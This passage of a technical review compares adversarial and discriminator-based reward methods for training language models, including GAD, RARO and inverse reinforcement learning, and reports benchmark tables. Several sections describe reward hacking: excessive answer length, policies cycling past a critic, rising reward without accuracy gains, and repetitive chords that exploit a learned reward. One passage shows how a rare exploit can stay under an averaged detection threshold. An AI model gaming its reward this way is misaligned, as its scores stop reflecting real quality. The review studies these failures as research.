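When the student skips the initial imitation stage, its answers differ more from the teacher's, and its scores fall by 1.1 points on chat prompts and 0.3 on the others. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to a discriminator that separates the two models' answers too easily, though this student also had one less pass of supervised training. Poor initial overlap therefore seems to hurt training without making it fail, at least when the student is already a competent chatbot. Starting with an untrained discriminator lowered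 scores further, to below those from imitation alone.

Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a stronger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's chat score from 48.9 to 47.8. This fits the earlier results on perfect discriminators.

Replacing the pairwise loss with ordinary logistic regression lowered the same student's score to 47.9, close to the 47.5 from imitation. In theory the two losses have the same optimum up to a constant per prompt, so the difference must come from finite data or from training. Logistic regression may do worse because it has to put the answers to easy and difficult prompts on a common scale, which the pairwise loss doesn't require.

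### Keeping earlier answers as negatives

GAD draws all its negatives from the current student, so its discriminator can get worse at detecting earlier mistakes. The Meta researchers keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher answer and student answer, and draw half of every discriminator batch from it. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator needs no extra compute. The student still trains only on new answers.

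They illustrate the effect with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time, and the current student writes it 20% of the time. With fresh negatives only, the difference in reward between A and B is

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77.

Suppose recent students wrote A half the time. The mixed pool then contains 35% A and 65% B, and the difference becomes

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01.

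A still earns more, but the reward depends less on one version of the student. Like any mixed pool, this one introduces a small bias.

The next table gives average scores over four sets of prompts, with three models as judges. The judges' scales differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Student | Judge | Imitation only | GAD | GAD with old negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
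| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Adding old negatives raised GAD's averages by between 1.0 and 2.0 points, and scores rose in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. These aren't 24 independent tests, because the judges marked the same answers, but the researchers also ran three paired training seeds for each student. The table also compares GAD with imitation. For the Qwen student, one judge scored GAD only 0.1 points higher.

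The researchers also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer. Over 748 updates, this accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with old negatives. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run of each method and the student was changing along with the discriminator. The average accuracy is more informative. It was 89% with GAD and 90% with old negatives, so these students remained easy to recognise for most of training.

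The theory behind the gain mostly restates its assumptions. *Persistent Negatives* proves that pooling gives a more accurate reward if training on fresh negatives is unbiased and pooling reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. The conclusion follows by subtraction, and the experiments don't measure bias or variance. The assumption of no bias is doubtful for a discriminator that separates the two sources this well, since a classifier is systematically wrong when there is a density chasm between its two classes.

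The pool also covers only the last 16 steps (4,096 entries at 256 comparisons per step), so the method can't protect against a bad behavior that returns after 50 steps.

### Differences among the student's own answers

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, study the scores that GRPO compares. They prove that if the teacher's score and the average student score are fixed, the pairwise loss is lowest when all the student's answers have the same score. The proof relies only on the loss being convex in each student score. For example, suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers average 0. The average loss is 0.127 if both student answers score 0, and 0.181 if one scores 1 and the other −1.

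This is consistent with the density-ratio result, which gives different answers different scores, because the proof of that result averages over everything the teacher might write, including answers similar to the student's better ones. The training set has only one teacher answer per prompt, so no student answer to that prompt ever counts as a success. Any useful ranking of the eight student answers has to come from what the discriminator learned on other prompts.

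GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group whose scores differ by a few thousandths produces updates as large as a group whose scores differ by several points, even if the small differences are noise. Cui and colleagues found that throughout a 1,500-step run with GAD, about 8.5% of groups had a standard deviation below 15% of the overall standard deviation at that step.

The remedy has two parts. While the discriminator trains, a penalty pulls the sorted scores in each group towards the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1. Before GRPO uses the scores, the program standardises them and raises their magnitudes to the power 1.5, which widens the larger gaps. The share of low-spread groups fell below 2%, and those that remained each consisted of eight identical answers. The judge's score for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 48.4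 to 50.2.

The wider spread is not evidence that the rewards became more accurate, because the penalty directly trains the discriminator to spread its scores. If eight answers are equally good, the discriminator still has to rank them, and GRPO then trains on that ranking. The penalty alone lowered the student's score to 47.5 after one adversarial pass but raised it to 49.6 after two. The improvement from the full method is better evidence, but its strength depends on what the judge measures.

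### What judge scores leave out

Ye and colleagues and Cui and colleagues used the same grading instructions, which list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and "level of detail" as criteria. The frozen discriminator produced only one symptom of reward hacking, excessive length, and a smaller excess could raise a score under these instructions. Length can't explain all the differences in score, since the method from Cui and colleagues scored higher than GAD with shorter answers (an average of 328 tokens, compared with 438). Ye and colleagues also used the GPT-4o score to choose which version of each student to report, and rejected versions whose answers were too long. Their final scores therefore don't show how the average version behaved.

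The discriminator rewards resemblance to the teacher, which the score does not measure either. A perfect imitator would have scored the same as its teacher, but the largest Qwen student scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7.

Cui and colleagues also ran tests that a program can score. IFEval checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and Math500 checks final answers to mathematics problems. The table gives results for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters.

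| Training | Judge's score, chat prompts | IFEval, strict | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | not reported | 46.4% |
| Imitation only | 45.4 | 54.6% | 39.8% |
| GAD | 46.1 | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| GAD with both changes | 47.4 | 56.1% | 49.6% |

Imitation and GAD each raised the student's score from the judge by about four points, but both trained versions solved fewer mathematics problems than the untrained student. With 500 problems, GAD's drop is smaller than its standard error, while imitation's is about twice its standard error. The chat scores did not show these drops. Only 3.4% of the training prompts involved mathematics, so the drops aren't a failure at the intended task.

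The ranking can also depend on the judge. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced the usual judge for the 3-billion-parameter student, GAD had a higher average score than imitation (56.4 against 55.7) but beat the reference answer less often (50.1% against 54.7%). Cui and colleagues report very narrow confidence intervals for their main scores, but these come from marking the same answers repeatedly, so they don't include variation between training runs.

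### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check the answers to a task, an experimenter can compare the learned reward with real success. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) do this in *Escaping the Verifier* with a method called RARO, in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it is given the question, the policy's answer and an expert's answer, reasons about the two answers, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

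In the mathematics tasks, the critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy earns 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie. An ideal critic should therefore declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy's reward still comes from telling expert and policy answers apart, but it is always between 0 and 1 and is no longer a log-ratio.

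The table gives accuracy. Countdown problems require an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a broad collection of mathematics problems. In the last row, an answer checker provided the reward during training.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 3 billion | DeepMath, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
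| Imitation | 40.7% | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| Answer checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from training with the answer checker on Countdown, and between 55% and 60% on DeepMath. This is the best evidence in these studies that a policy can optimise an adversarial reward and get better at the real task.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however. The expert's DeepMath answer is correct, so the critic's input always includes the correct answer, although it is unlabelled. If the two answers agree, the critic can declare a tie without solving the problem, and the policy receives a reward of 0.6 for its correct answer. When the critic had to judge answers one at a time, accuracy at the smallest model size fell from 41.3% to 36.9%.

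The buffer of past answers mattered even more. It holds all of the policy's past answers, not just those from the last few steps, and supplies half of the critic's comparisons. Without it, accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as imitation. After around 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing widely as the policy cycled through strategies that the critic no longer detected. Eventually the critic labelled every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. Retraining on fresh negatives kept GAD stable, but it was not enough here.

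Cai and colleagues also trained models to write poems, using published poems as the expert answers. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time when the model was trained with RARO, compared with 5.9% when it was trained by imitation. The rewards of both roles oscillated during RARO training. Because there is no way to check a poem, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement is specific to GPT-5's preferences.

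Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the discriminator's logit itself as a reward for each token of a model's reasoning. They worry that a discriminator will learn the expert's style instead of the quality of the reasoning, so they change what counts as a success. The positive class contains expert reasoning and any student reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer. The negative class contains student reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with deliberate errors added.

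Both classes now contain both styles, and the student's successes no longer count as negatives, so the logit compares success with failure instead of expert with student. But the method needs final answers that a program can compare, which is nearly the same as having an answer key.

The discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last token. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics (GSM8K), mixed academic questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason).

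| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Reward from the last token | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| Reward from every fifteenth token | 78.8% | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| Reward from every token | 38.4% | 43.8% | 66.5% |

Across three models and three datasets, the last-token reward beat imitation in seven of nine cases. Scoring every token was much less reliable. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the policy's reward. On MMLU-Pro, they also saw the learned reward rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, and this happened more often when they scored more tokens. Either exploitation of the reward or growth in the discriminator's logits during training could produce this pattern.

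Training against the per-token reward left the model far less accurate on GSM8K than imitation learning did, but the reward could still be used to tell many right answers from wrong ones among the model's own samples. Choosing the answer with the highest average reward out of 16 raised the trained model's accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%.

### A discriminator as a check on another reward

In live music, a discriminator can keep a policy from exploiting a different learned reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025) trains a model to play chords under a melody as a musician performs it, without access to the upcoming notes. The main reward comes from networks that score how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained on this reward learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. A KL penalty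 towards a second model with access to the whole melody didn't prevent this.

Wu and colleagues added −log(1 − D) to the main reward, where D is the output of a discriminator whose success examples are chord sequences from a dataset. The discriminator receives the chords without the melody. It can easily distinguish endless repetition from real accompaniment, so repetition gets almost no reward from this term. Realistic chords that ignore the melody get little from the main reward.

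For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1 (for a single sequence, a reward above 1 means D is above 0.63). Otherwise it stays frozen, which gives the policy a fixed target. A policy that learns to exploit the frozen discriminator will usually push the average above 1 and restart the updates.

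Wu and colleagues tested the model on fixed melodies, on melodies played by a second model, and in live sessions with 12 expert musicians. Its chords were more varied and fitted the melody better than those of a model trained by reinforcement learning without the discriminator, and it adapted faster. The musicians also felt more in control of the performance.

Because the schedule depends on an average, it can miss a rare exploit. If 10% of the policy's sequences had D = 0.999 and the rest each received a reward of 0.3, the average reward would be 0.96 and the discriminator would stay frozen. At 15%, the average would be about 1.3 and the updates would resume.
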